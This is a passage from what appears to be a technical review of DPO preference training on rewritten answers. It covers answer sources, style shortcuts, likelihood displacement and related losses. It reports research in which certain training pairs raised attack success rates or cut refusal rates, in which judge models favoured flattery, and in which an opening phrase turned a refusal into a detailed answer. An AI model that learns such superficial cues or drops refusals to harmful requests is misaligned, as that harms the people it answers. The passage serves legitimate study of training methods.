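In *More is Less*, the largest comparison of answer sources, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied safety. They fine-tuned six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of general and safety data. They then trained each model with DPO on 10,000 pairs, keeping the prompts the same and changing only the source of the answers.

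With general prompts, changing the source moved each model's average over five benchmarks by at most two points. But most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which reveal little about how a model writes.

The differences were large with safety prompts. Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The table gives averages over the six models.

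| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people in the original dataset | The model's own | 57% |
| Written by a larger open model | The model's own | 55% |
| Written by GPT-4o | The model's own | 54% |
| Best of a pool from 11 models | Worst of the same pool | 22% |
| Best of the model's own samples | Worst of the model's own samples | 14% |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own samples gave the lowest rate for every model. The training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the preferred ones, but fell slowly when the model's own samples were used. Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for the best and worst of the model's own samples overlapped. They conclude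 that the models had learned superficial cues instead of safe behaviour.

Their attempts to find those cues failed. Models trained on the starting pairs had an attack success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of the preferred and rejected answers gave 49%, removing leftover formatting such as speaker labels and list symbols gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant answers gave 53%. With 100 test requests, none of these changes is clearly more than chance. Either the models used subtler cues or something else caused the damage.

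The choice of rejected answers is another possible cause. In the three worst datasets, the rejected answer was whatever the model wrote. Because the model had already been fine-tuned for safety, some of those answers were presumably refusals, which DPO would have made less likely. In the two best datasets, a reward model chose the worst answer to reject, which avoids this problem. Between those two datasets, outside answers raised the rate from 14% to 22%, a much smaller effect. On a cruder measure based on stock refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models even did better than the model's own samples, at 36% against 54%.

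Easily separated pairs are therefore a warning sign, but the study doesn't prove that traces caused the unsafe behaviour. It also didn't include rewritten answers. A revision of the model's own draft should be harder to tell from that draft than an independent GPT-4o answer would be, so rewriting probably has a smaller effect.

### Other measurements of style shortcuts

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* compared answer lengths in pairs where Qwen3 4B always wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B always wrote the rejected one. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. In the original dataset, which used many models and a judge, the preferred answer was longer in 55% of pairs.

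Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of almost equal length to school mathematics problems, but their formatting differed. A classifier that used only formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one about 83% of the time. For another pair of models, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, it did so 100% of the time. Models trained with DPO on fixed-model pairs learned to rank the answers correctly far more often than models trained on the original pairs, but their benchmark scores improved much less.

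Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied preference pairs in which the answers often differed only in style. They first trained Llama 3 8B on synthetic text about 265 stories and articles. For DPO, they used reference answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so DPO was lowering the probability of correct answers because of their wording. Accuracy on questions about the stories and articles was 56.2% before DPO. It never rose above 52.8% with the settings from the original DPO paper, and reached only 56.5% with the best settings they found.

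A rewriter that edits every draft creates the same situation. If the model already gives the right cooking time for eggs and the rewriter only adds praise and bullet points, training on the pair teaches the model nothing about cooking eggs and makes a correct answer less likely.

### When people or judges like the trace

A trace of the rewriter's style isn't always harmful, since people may like it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by having GPT-4o exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time. For each feature, they compared the choices of reward models and judge models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers.

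The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39% of cases on average, but in only about 15% when the feature was a list format. People evidently liked lists too, since annotators in a sample of the reward models' training data had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. But judge models chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about half. The egg answer's bullets might therefore be an improvement for many readers, whereas its cheerful opening would mostly just raise its score from a judge model.

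A judge's preferences can affect training labels as well as win rates. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel pairs they had originally labelled by model size. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and they suspect this is why it did poorly once AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length.

Judges may also favor text that resembles their own. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* lists similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the answer as one of the superficial factors that sway judges, citing earlier work on "preference leakage". If a developer uses one model to rewrite, filter and score answers, this bias can affect both the filtering and the scoring.

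### RATE and the rewrite of a rewrite

Researchers who use rewriting to measure reward models have faced the same problem. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a reward model values a single attribute, such as positive sentiment. When GPT-4o was told to rewrite answers by changing only that attribute, it also corrected typos. The obvious method, comparing the reward for each answer with the reward for its rewrite, therefore doesn't isolate the attribute's effect.

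They showed that such side effects matter by rewriting answers twice, flipping the sentiment and then flipping it back. The second rewrite did not restore the original distribution of rewards, as it would have if only the sentiment had changed.

Their solution is to ignore the original and compare the first rewrite with the second. If $R$ is the reward, $y$ has the attribute, and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ and $\text{Re}(y,1)$ are rewrites without and with it, the estimated effect for that answer is

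$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so its habits cancel on average.

To test this, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over many reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the number of typos grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

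The guarantee assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it.

A DPO pair with the draft as the rejected answer and the rewrite as the preferred one has the same flaw as the single-rewrite comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to applying RATE to training, but they used double rewrites only for their test pairs. To train reward models, they had GPT-4o add an unwanted feature to the rejected answer and left the preferred answer unchanged. This reduced the average conflict with human judgments from 39.4% to 32.5%, although conflict increased for lists and flattery. Because GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answers, a reward model might also learn to penalize GPT-4o's style in general. Nobody seems to have trained a model with DPO on rewrites paired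 with rewrites of rewrites.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Controlling length is the simplest precaution against the model learning the rewriter's style. *More is Less* matched average lengths without clear benefit. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes a pipeline that drops pairs whose length ratio is below 0.6 or above 1.5. It also copies the preferred answer's reasoning into the rejected answer, so that the model can't tell the two apart by their reasoning. A length limit discards some good rewrites, since adding a useful tip makes an answer longer, and it doesn't control for differences in praise or bullet points.

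Developers can change the loss instead of the data. SamPO, a variant of DPO, computes the implicit rewards from equal numbers of tokens in the two answers. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 57.3%, but the model's answers shrank to only "Answer: X".

Yamamoto and Kawahara's method uses a judge model to find the pairs that differ only in style, then reverses them, so that training treats the rejected answer as the preferred one. If a share $p$ of the pairs differ factually, each reversed pair gets the weight $p/(1-p)$. With $p=1/3$, the weight is 1/2, so the total push toward the style is $\tfrac13-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=0$, while the push toward the factual corrections remains.

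Accuracy rose to 59.2% at the best checkpoint and averaged 58.6% across the best checkpoints of three runs. On a second benchmark about facts that change over time, 85% of the pairs differed only in style. Plain DPO lowered accuracy there from 88.5% to 73.8%, while the new method raised it to 98.2%, though in a single run. The cancellation holds only at the start of training and only if the style difference is about the same in every pair, which is plausible when one rewriter has edited everything. The method also needs a judge to assess every pair, and too much training made the model repeat itself in 14% of its answers.

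Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style, and labels each answer as preferred half the time. For the egg question, a tie could pair the plain nine-minute answer with the same answer in bullets. If the model's margin between them is $m$, the average loss is $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)]$, which is lowest at $m=0$. The gradient with respect to $m$ is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie has no effect if the margin is already zero. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest margins, and report that this reduces reliance on style as much as random selection does, with fewer ties.

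The developer has to know which trace to remove and be able to change it without changing the content. A language model can make that change, and its unintended habits also cancel out because either version may be labeled preferred. But if the rewriting model accidentally improves the answer, the trained model learns to ignore that improvement.

Mixing answers from several sources also helps somewhat. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* replaced the fixed pair of models with nine models in three tiers of ability, without using a judge to label the pairs. Average benchmark gains rose for three of the four trained models (from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, for example) but stayed well below those from the judge-labelled data. Models in the middle tier wrote both preferred and rejected answers, so their style appeared on both sides. If several rewriters edited only the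 preferred answers, each one's quirks would appear in fewer of them, but any habit they shared, such as frequent use of bullets, would still distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

The target model can also write the preferred answers itself. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, reports that training on human-written refusals of unsafe requests made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on refusals that the model wrote itself, prompted by a special instruction, taught it to refuse without these side effects. Using the model's own answers avoids introducing another writer's style, but limits the corrections to those the model can make. A model asked to revise its own text can also develop new habits, like the strings of emojis that Zhang found in Llama 3 8B's revisions.

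### Remedies that remain proposals

Passing both answers through the rewriter would apply RATE's idea most directly. The rewriter would correct the egg draft, then put "three minutes" back into the corrected version and change nothing else. Both answers would then have the praise and the bullets, so these features would largely cancel in the loss. The extra cost is modest, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

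The bigger difficulty is getting realistic errors. Jiang and colleagues got worse results when they had a language model degrade good answers. Adding an error is also a different task from correcting one, so the side effects may differ, and the rejected answer would no longer be the model's own text. The rewriter could instead restyle the original draft and leave its errors alone, but it may correct some of them anyway, as GPT-4o did with typos.

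Answers grew longer after CLAIR training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest designing the reviser so that it doesn't lengthen the answers it revises, but they didn't test this. Instructing the reviser not to add length would be easy to try.

The last proposal is to train a simple classifier on surface features such as length, bullet points and opening words, and discard the pairs whose answers it easily distinguishes. Wang and colleagues used their classifier only to analyze datasets. The closest tested method is Huang and Goyal's selection of pairs by DCRM, but it penalizes every difference between the answers, including the correction.

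If the rewriter leaves the same trace on every answer, the classifier will separate nearly all the pairs, and discarding them will leave little data. The remaining pairs may still share a weaker version of the trace. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that dropping the style-only pairs left accuracy at about its starting level, while reversing them raised it. In *More is Less*, the safest models came from datasets of moderate separability rather than the lowest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the least separable pairs differed too little in safety for a model to learn from them.

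The classifier is more useful as a check before training. A developer can fit it on some of the prompts and test it on the rest. If it can identify the preferred egg answer and 90% of the other preferred answers from praise and bullets alone, the developer needs to change the rewriter's instructions before training on its output.

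## Whether the model can learn from text it would not have written

Even a rewriter with no stylistic habits would produce text that the model being trained would rarely write itself. DPO measures changes in probability relative to the reference model, so a rewrite that starts out very improbable can stay that way, or become even less likely, while the loss falls as intended.

### How improbable a rewrite is

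Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, measured how well a text fits the model in training. Their consistency weight, borrowed from an earlier method called WPO, compares the probability of each token with what is normal for the model at that point:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This sum equals the average probability of a token that the model samples at that position, so the weight is close to 1 for the model's own text and lower for less probable text.

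Answers that Gemma 2 9B wrote from the prompt alone had an average weight of 0.91, while answers by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.54. When Gemma rewrote Qwen's answers "in its own tone", the average was 0.68. Gemma wrote these versions with Qwen's answer in its context, but the weight depends on an answer's probability given the prompt alone. A revision of Gemma's own draft would presumably have a higher weight.

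If the probability per token falls from 0.91 to 0.68, a drop of about 25%, a 100-token rewrite is roughly $e^{29}$, or four trillion, times less probable than an ordinary answer. This estimate is rough because the denominators differ between texts. With $\beta=0.1$, the two log-probabilities in a pair need to move apart by only 20 to produce a margin of 2. DPO could therefore cut the loss on such a pair from 0.69 to 0.13 and still leave the rewrite less probable than the draft.

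D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 100 held-out pairs from each of their datasets, including CLAIR, during training. Both answers started out probable when the model had written them itself, and improbable when other models had written them. In the CLAIR pairs, only the drafts started out probable. Training raised the implicit reward of the revisions above that of the drafts, as intended, but the drafts remained more probable.

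Some preference-training methods drop the reference model and directly compare the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. By that comparison, the CLAIR pairs would still be in the wrong order after training, so such a method would keep adjusting the model to correct the order of pairs that DPO treats as nearly learned.

The curves compare the probabilities of two exact texts, so they don't show that the model still makes the old mistakes. A longer text is usually less probable whatever it contains. A model could nearly always give the right cooking time in its own words and still assign a lower probability to the rewriter's exact wording than to the old draft. The model trained on CLAIR pairs improved on benchmark questions when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a suitable loss.

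### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Both answers can also become less likely and still produce the same margin of 2. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 25, the preferred answer is about 150 times less likely than before, but the DPO loss is as low as if its log-probability had risen by 20 and the rejected answer's had stayed the same.

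*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training reduces the loss. Probabilities sum to 1, so other answers must gain what the preferred ones lose. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, a shift in probability from "nine to ten minutes" to "about ten minutes" is benign, but a shift to "five minutes" makes the model more likely to give a wrong answer.

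Razin and colleagues found displacement even in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in a single token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

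| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |

The probability went to harmless variants when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, it often went to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one.

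At each position, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. It scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of $h$ and that token's own vector, $W$. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the score of every token whose vector has a component in that direction.

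In a made-up example, each token has a vector of two numbers, the first for negativity and the second for everyday use. "No" is $(1,1)$, "Never" is $(2,0)$ and "Yes" is $(-1,1)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(-1,1)$. A step equal to this difference changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", but after enough such steps most of the probability goes to "Yes". Training also changes the token vectors, which this example ignores.

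Correcting a single word can go wrong in the same way. Replacing "three" with "nine" in the egg answer directly affects only the scores of those two words, but it could also move the shared embedding toward "twelve".

### Why similar answers are risky

For whole answers, the arithmetic of one training step shows when the preferred answer loses probability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities, and $\eta$ the learning rate. At the first step, when every pair has a weight of 1/2, the pair's own update changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

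$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

If the two gradients are at right angles ($g_w\cdot g_l = 0$), a training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the step lowers both.

Suppose $g_w=(10,\,0)$ and $g_l=(10.6,\,0.8)$, which are nearly the same vector. For each unit the gap between the log-probabilities widens, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 6 and the rejected answer's falls by 7. A slightly different $g_l$ would make both rise by similar amounts. When the answers are very similar, most of the change in log-probability is common to both, and the loss doesn't control whether that shared change is a rise or a fall.

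Razin and colleagues derive a measure of this risk by treating the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score means a greater risk of displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely. On UltraFeedback and another common dataset, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while measures of shared words did not.

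Length affects the score too. If all the embeddings were the same unit vector, a preferred answer of 120 tokens and a rejected one of 100 would give a score of $12{,}000-14{,}400=-2{,}400$. With the lengths swapped, the score would be $+2{,}000$. Real embeddings vary, but the formula suggests that adding a cold-water tip to the preferred answer is less risky than trimming it.

Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Displacement may also have contributed to the unsafe models in *More is Less*, where both answers in some pairs were probably refusals.

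Kim and colleagues suggest that a preferred answer can also become less likely because of the other pairs in the dataset. In their experiments, one training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, but one step on a whole batch made many preferred answers less likely. They attribute this to updates away from a rejected answer, which also lower the probability of answers with related meanings, including some that are preferred in other pairs.

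The same formula gives the change in one preferred answer's log-probability as the sum of its gradient's overlap with $g_w-g_l$ for every pair in the batch, so its own pair may contribute very little. Kim and colleagues' single-pair result doesn't contradict that of Razin and colleagues, who trained on one prompt for many steps and chose tokens with closely related meanings.

When the preferred answers are rewrites, the rejected answers may all be drafts by the same model. A rewrite that keeps most of its draft's wording resembles both that draft and, to some degree, the drafts for other prompts. Updates that push the model away from all these drafts could therefore lower the probability of the wording the rewriter kept.

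### A problem for minimal revision

This conflicts with the view that revisions should be small. Text that both answers share cancels in the loss, which helps the model learn the right difference, but the loss also constrains the preferred answer's probability less when the answers are similar.

Pal and colleagues (2024) developed DPO-Positive to address the problem. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, adopted it for a Polish language model after trying several alternatives. By their account, the fall in the preferred answer's probability is most likely when the two answers differ very little, and DPO-Positive improves on DPO most when the edit distance is small. They write the loss as

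$$-\log\sigma\left(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right).$$

The last term is zero as long as the preferred answer is at least as probable as it was in the reference model. Once the answer becomes less probable, the term subtracts from the margin, so the model can no longer easily reduce the loss by lowering the probability of both answers. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

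Ociepa and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$ and $\lambda=2.5$. In the printed formula, $\beta$ does not multiply the penalty, so a fall of 1 in the preferred answer's log-probability cancels the benefit of a fall of 51 in the rejected answer's. If $\beta$ did multiply the penalty, the figure would be 3.5 instead of 51, which seems more sensible. Developers who copy these settings should check whether their software multiplies the penalty by $\beta$.

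*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1, which reduces how far the preferred answer's probability falls along with the rejected answer's. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the gradients of the two answers had a positive inner product in 71.4% of cases, so for most pairs the change should make the preferred answer more likely than it would be under DPO. It also shrinks the margin between the two answers, and the paper recommends a factor close to 1. Yang and colleagues also found that plain DPO lowered the average probability of preferred answers on test prompts as well as training prompts.

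They blame displacement on similar answers, and give two examples from UltraFeedback. In one, both answers are "Female." Identical answers cancel exactly in the DPO loss, so the model learns nothing from that pair and the pair can't cause displacement. The second example illustrates the problem better. The preferred answer says that Dan, "the protagonist", got a coke out of the cooler, and the rejected one says the same without describing Dan.

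None of this rules out small edits. Nearly identical texts usually have similar internal representations, but Razin and colleagues found that counting shared words was a poor way to identify the dangerous pairs. Jiang and colleagues also got better results with lightly edited answers than with the original ones. Filtering out pairs with similar answers may remove many of the most precise corrections. A loss that protects the preferred answer's probability lets a developer keep them.

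### Anchored Preference Optimization

Raising the preferred answer's probability is only desirable if that answer is at least as good as what the model already writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine preferred answers that score 8 out of 10, rejected answers that score 6 and a model whose own answers score 9. Training that makes the preferred answers more likely would then make the model worse. In UltraFeedback, models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers.

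Their solution, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), lets the developer choose which way the probabilities should move. The two main versions use these losses, with $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\hat r_w)-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l).$$

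APO-zero treats the two answers separately, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected answer's more. At the first step, the two terms of APO-down's loss cancel out for the preferred answer, so only the rejected answer's probability changes. As the margin between the answers grows, the term that raises the preferred answer's probability weakens, and the other term begins to lower it.

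The values below, calculated from the formulas, show three ways to reach a margin of 2. Lower loss is better, but losses are comparable only within a column.

| Implicit reward of preferred answer | Implicit reward of rejected answer | DPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −1.0 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| +2.5 | +0.5 | 0.13 | −0.30 | +0.04 |
| −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.13 | −0.30 | −0.50 |

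DPO doesn't distinguish between the rows. APO-zero favours the first, where the answers' probabilities move in opposite directions, and APO-down favours the last, where both probabilities fall.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues expected APO-zero to work better than APO-down when the preferred answers are better than the model's own, and worse when they aren't. Their main results mostly fit this prediction. APO-zero was best for CLAIR, where a stronger model had improved the drafts, while APO-down left the model worse than before training. APO-down was best for the UltraFeedback answers, most of which came from weaker models. The prediction failed for unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers paired with the model's own. Those answers should also have suited APO-zero, but plain SFT did better than any loss that compared the two answers.

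On every dataset, DPO began like APO-zero, with high implicit rewards, and later behaved like APO-down. The formula for one training step suggests why, at least for CLAIR. An improbable text usually has a larger gradient than a probable one, so the first updates should raise the revision's probability. As training continues, the weight on each pair shrinks and the gradients change, and the loss does not prevent that probability from falling again.

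A developer has good reason to use APO-zero when a competent rewriter edits the model's own drafts. The choice is harder when the rewriter edits answers from an old dataset, because a rewritten answer can be better than the original but still worse than what the model would write now. Scoring the rewrites alongside fresh answers from the model would help the developer choose. A mixed dataset may need both losses, each applied to different pairs.

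### Rewriting compared with continuing

*InCo-DPO* offers the most direct test of how a text's source affects DPO. Wang and colleagues wanted answers as good as a stronger model's but more probable under the model in training. They had Qwen2.5-72B write just the first few tokens of an answer and let the model in training finish it. They compared these continuations with Gemma's rewrites of complete Qwen answers.

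Each prompt had five answers of the same kind, and a reward model picked the best as preferred and the worst as rejected. In a rewritten pair, both answers therefore had the rewriter's habits. The table gives the answers' average reward and consistency weight, and the results of DPO on Gemma 2 9B.

| Source of both answers | Reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
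|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma alone | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen alone | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemma continuing Qwen's opening | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Gemma rewriting Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

The rewrites had as high a reward as Qwen's answers, but training on them worked no better than training on Gemma's own answers. The continuations had nearly the same reward but a much higher consistency weight, and training on them gave clearly better results.

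Giving the model a few opening tokens is enough to improve its answer. Wang and colleagues found that the reward of an answer's first 100 tokens correlated with the reward of the whole answer at 0.81, so a good start tends to lead to a good answer. In one example, the user asks for a specific event, and the model refuses when it writes alone but describes an event in detail when its answer starts with "A few years ago". Most of the gain in reward came from the first ten tokens given to the model, and the reward began to fall beyond about 50.

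Continuation had some advantages in the comparison. Wang and colleagues searched for good training settings for it but used settings recommended in earlier work for Gemma's own answers. They also sampled the continuations at a lower temperature, which makes the text less random and raises the consistency weight. Continuation still scored 70.6% on AlpacaEval 2 at the same temperature as Gemma's own answers, so temperature explains only part of the gain.

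Changing the loss to WPO improved the results for rewriting. WPO multiplies each pair's loss by its consistency weight, so pairs the model would hardly ever write have less influence. With WPO, the rewrites scored 75.7% on AlpacaEval 2, ahead of the continuations at 73.1%, but the continuations stayed ahead on Arena-Hard, at 63.7% to 61.0%. This is the best evidence that low probability, rather than poor content, had held the rewrites back, but it isn't conclusive because WPO improved the results for continuations too.

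Rewriting also depended heavily on the prompt. Repeating the user's question in the rewriting prompt raised the consistency weight. A prompt that worked for Gemma could make Llama 3's rewrites score lower than the answers it wrote unaided, even though the answers it was rewriting were better than its own. The experiment didn't test minimal correction of the model's own draft, which should fit the model better than a rewrite of an answer from another source.

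### Fine-tuning on the rewrites first

Another solution is to make the rewrites more probable before DPO starts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this with models that describe images. The model wrote a description, and GPT-4V scored each sentence for hallucination and corrected the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these corrections and on the dataset's reference answers. The fine-tuned model was both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, with the original descriptions as the rejected answers.

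Yang and colleagues argue that without this step DPO can never learn a preferred answer whose probability is close to zero in the reference model, because the penalty for diverging from that model grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. This claim is too strong, because language models give every text some probability above zero and the penalty grows only logarithmically as that probability falls. Raising an answer's probability from $e^{-100}$ to 1% adds about 0.95 to the divergence, before multiplying by $\beta$.

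Their second argument, about the weight DPO gives each pair, is more convincing. Raising the preferred answer's probability from $e^{-100}$ to 1% increases its log-probability by about 95, which is an implicit reward of 9.5 when $\beta=0.1$. If the rejected answer's probability doesn't change, the pair's weight has by then fallen to about 0.00007, so training on that pair practically stops long before the model is likely to produce the preferred answer. SFT has no such weight, so it keeps raising the answer's probability for as long as the answer remains improbable.

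Fine-tuning before DPO gave much better results than DPO alone for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, trained with 4,800 examples. For the 7-billion-parameter version, Yang and colleagues report that their method reduced the hallucination rate by 13.26% on one benchmark and 5.39% on another compared with the previous best method, which used 16,000 examples. These reductions don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning first, because the DPO loss has other additions, such as extra weight on corrected sentences and pairs that contrast the real image with a distorted one.

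Some of the benefit may come from imitating good answers. Dong and colleagues found that fine-tuning first also helped with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, so the pattern isn't limited to images.

### Human refusals and the model's own

*Index SLM Technical Report* also attributes the side effects of training on human-written refusals to their low probability. Those refusals had high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token, so the team used the model's own refusals instead.

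The published example suggests another possible cause. In response to a question about how to make a computer virus, the human writer apologizes, says they can't answer "this question" for now and invites another one, a reply that would fit any prompt. The model's own refusal specifically declines to help with creating computer viruses. A model trained to prefer the first kind of refusal could learn to give the same reply to harmless questions, regardless of how probable the wording was. The report gives no figures for the comparison, so readers can't tell how large the side effects were or separate the two explanations.

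### What could reconcile the findings

Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that raising the quality of preferred answers from a mixture of sources improved DPO far more than changing the rejected answers did. The amount of earlier training may explain part of the difference. When Wang and colleagues used a lightly trained version of Mistral 7B, answers from Qwen2.5-72B worked significantly better than the model's own. With Gemma 2 9B and the Instruct version of Llama 3 8B, which their developers had already trained extensively, Qwen's answers worked slightly worse than the models' own. Pan and colleagues also started from a model that had only been through SFT.

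This can't be the whole explanation. Dong and colleagues' initial model was also weak, but training it on pairs that ranked GPT-4 Turbo's answers above the model's own helped much less than SFT did. In those pairs, only the preferred answer came from outside the model, as in most rewriting pipelines. In Wang and colleagues' test with Mistral, both answers came from Qwen, so the model couldn't use a difference in source to tell them apart.

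One experiment could test both explanations. A team would train an SFT model and a fully trained version of the same model on the same rewrites, running each twice, once with the original drafts as the rejected answers and once with worse rewrites. It would also need to record the preferred answers' log-probabilities throughout, since it couldn't tell from the loss and the margin whether the model was becoming more likely to write those answers.

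## What rewriting gains at a fixed training budget

Even if a model learns well from rewritten answers, a developer could have put the same effort into sampling more answers, discarding bad pairs or training the model to imitate a stronger one. Whether rewriting is worthwhile depends on which of these alternatives it is compared with and on what the experimenter holds constant.

### Three budgets

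The easiest comparison gives each method the same number of pairs and training steps. This budget excludes calls to the rewriter, so the result shows which pairs improve the model more, but not which pairs justify the resources needed to produce them.

A developer with a fixed sum of money needs to compare methods at equal total cost, counting each method's data as well as its training. The data costs include the rewriter's calls, the sampled answers, the reward model's scoring and the raters' time.

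A fair test may also require giving both methods access to the stronger model. If GPT-4 Turbo corrects the cooking time in the egg answer, the rival method should also be able to use GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge or an author. Otherwise the test can't separate the benefit of editing from the benefit of using a more knowledgeable model.

| Comparison | Equal pairs and steps | Equal total cost | Equal access to a stronger model |
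|---|---|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues: revisions against the model's own judged samples | Nearly | No | Yes, as reviser or as judge |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues: revisions against unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers | Nearly | Probably close | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues: edited pairs against the original pairs | Yes | No | Only in part |
| Kim and colleagues: one round with better preferred answers against plain DPO | Yes | No | No, only one side uses the reward model |
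| Kim and colleagues: two rounds against plain DPO | No | No | No |
| Morimura and colleagues: filtered pairs against all pairs | No | No | Yes, neither side trains on a stronger model's answers |

The first two entries are marked "nearly" because discarding faulty revisions left CLAIR with about 10% fewer pairs, and so probably fewer steps per epoch. None of these comparisons was designed to equalize total cost, though Jiang and colleagues report what their rewriting cost.

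### CLAIR under different losses

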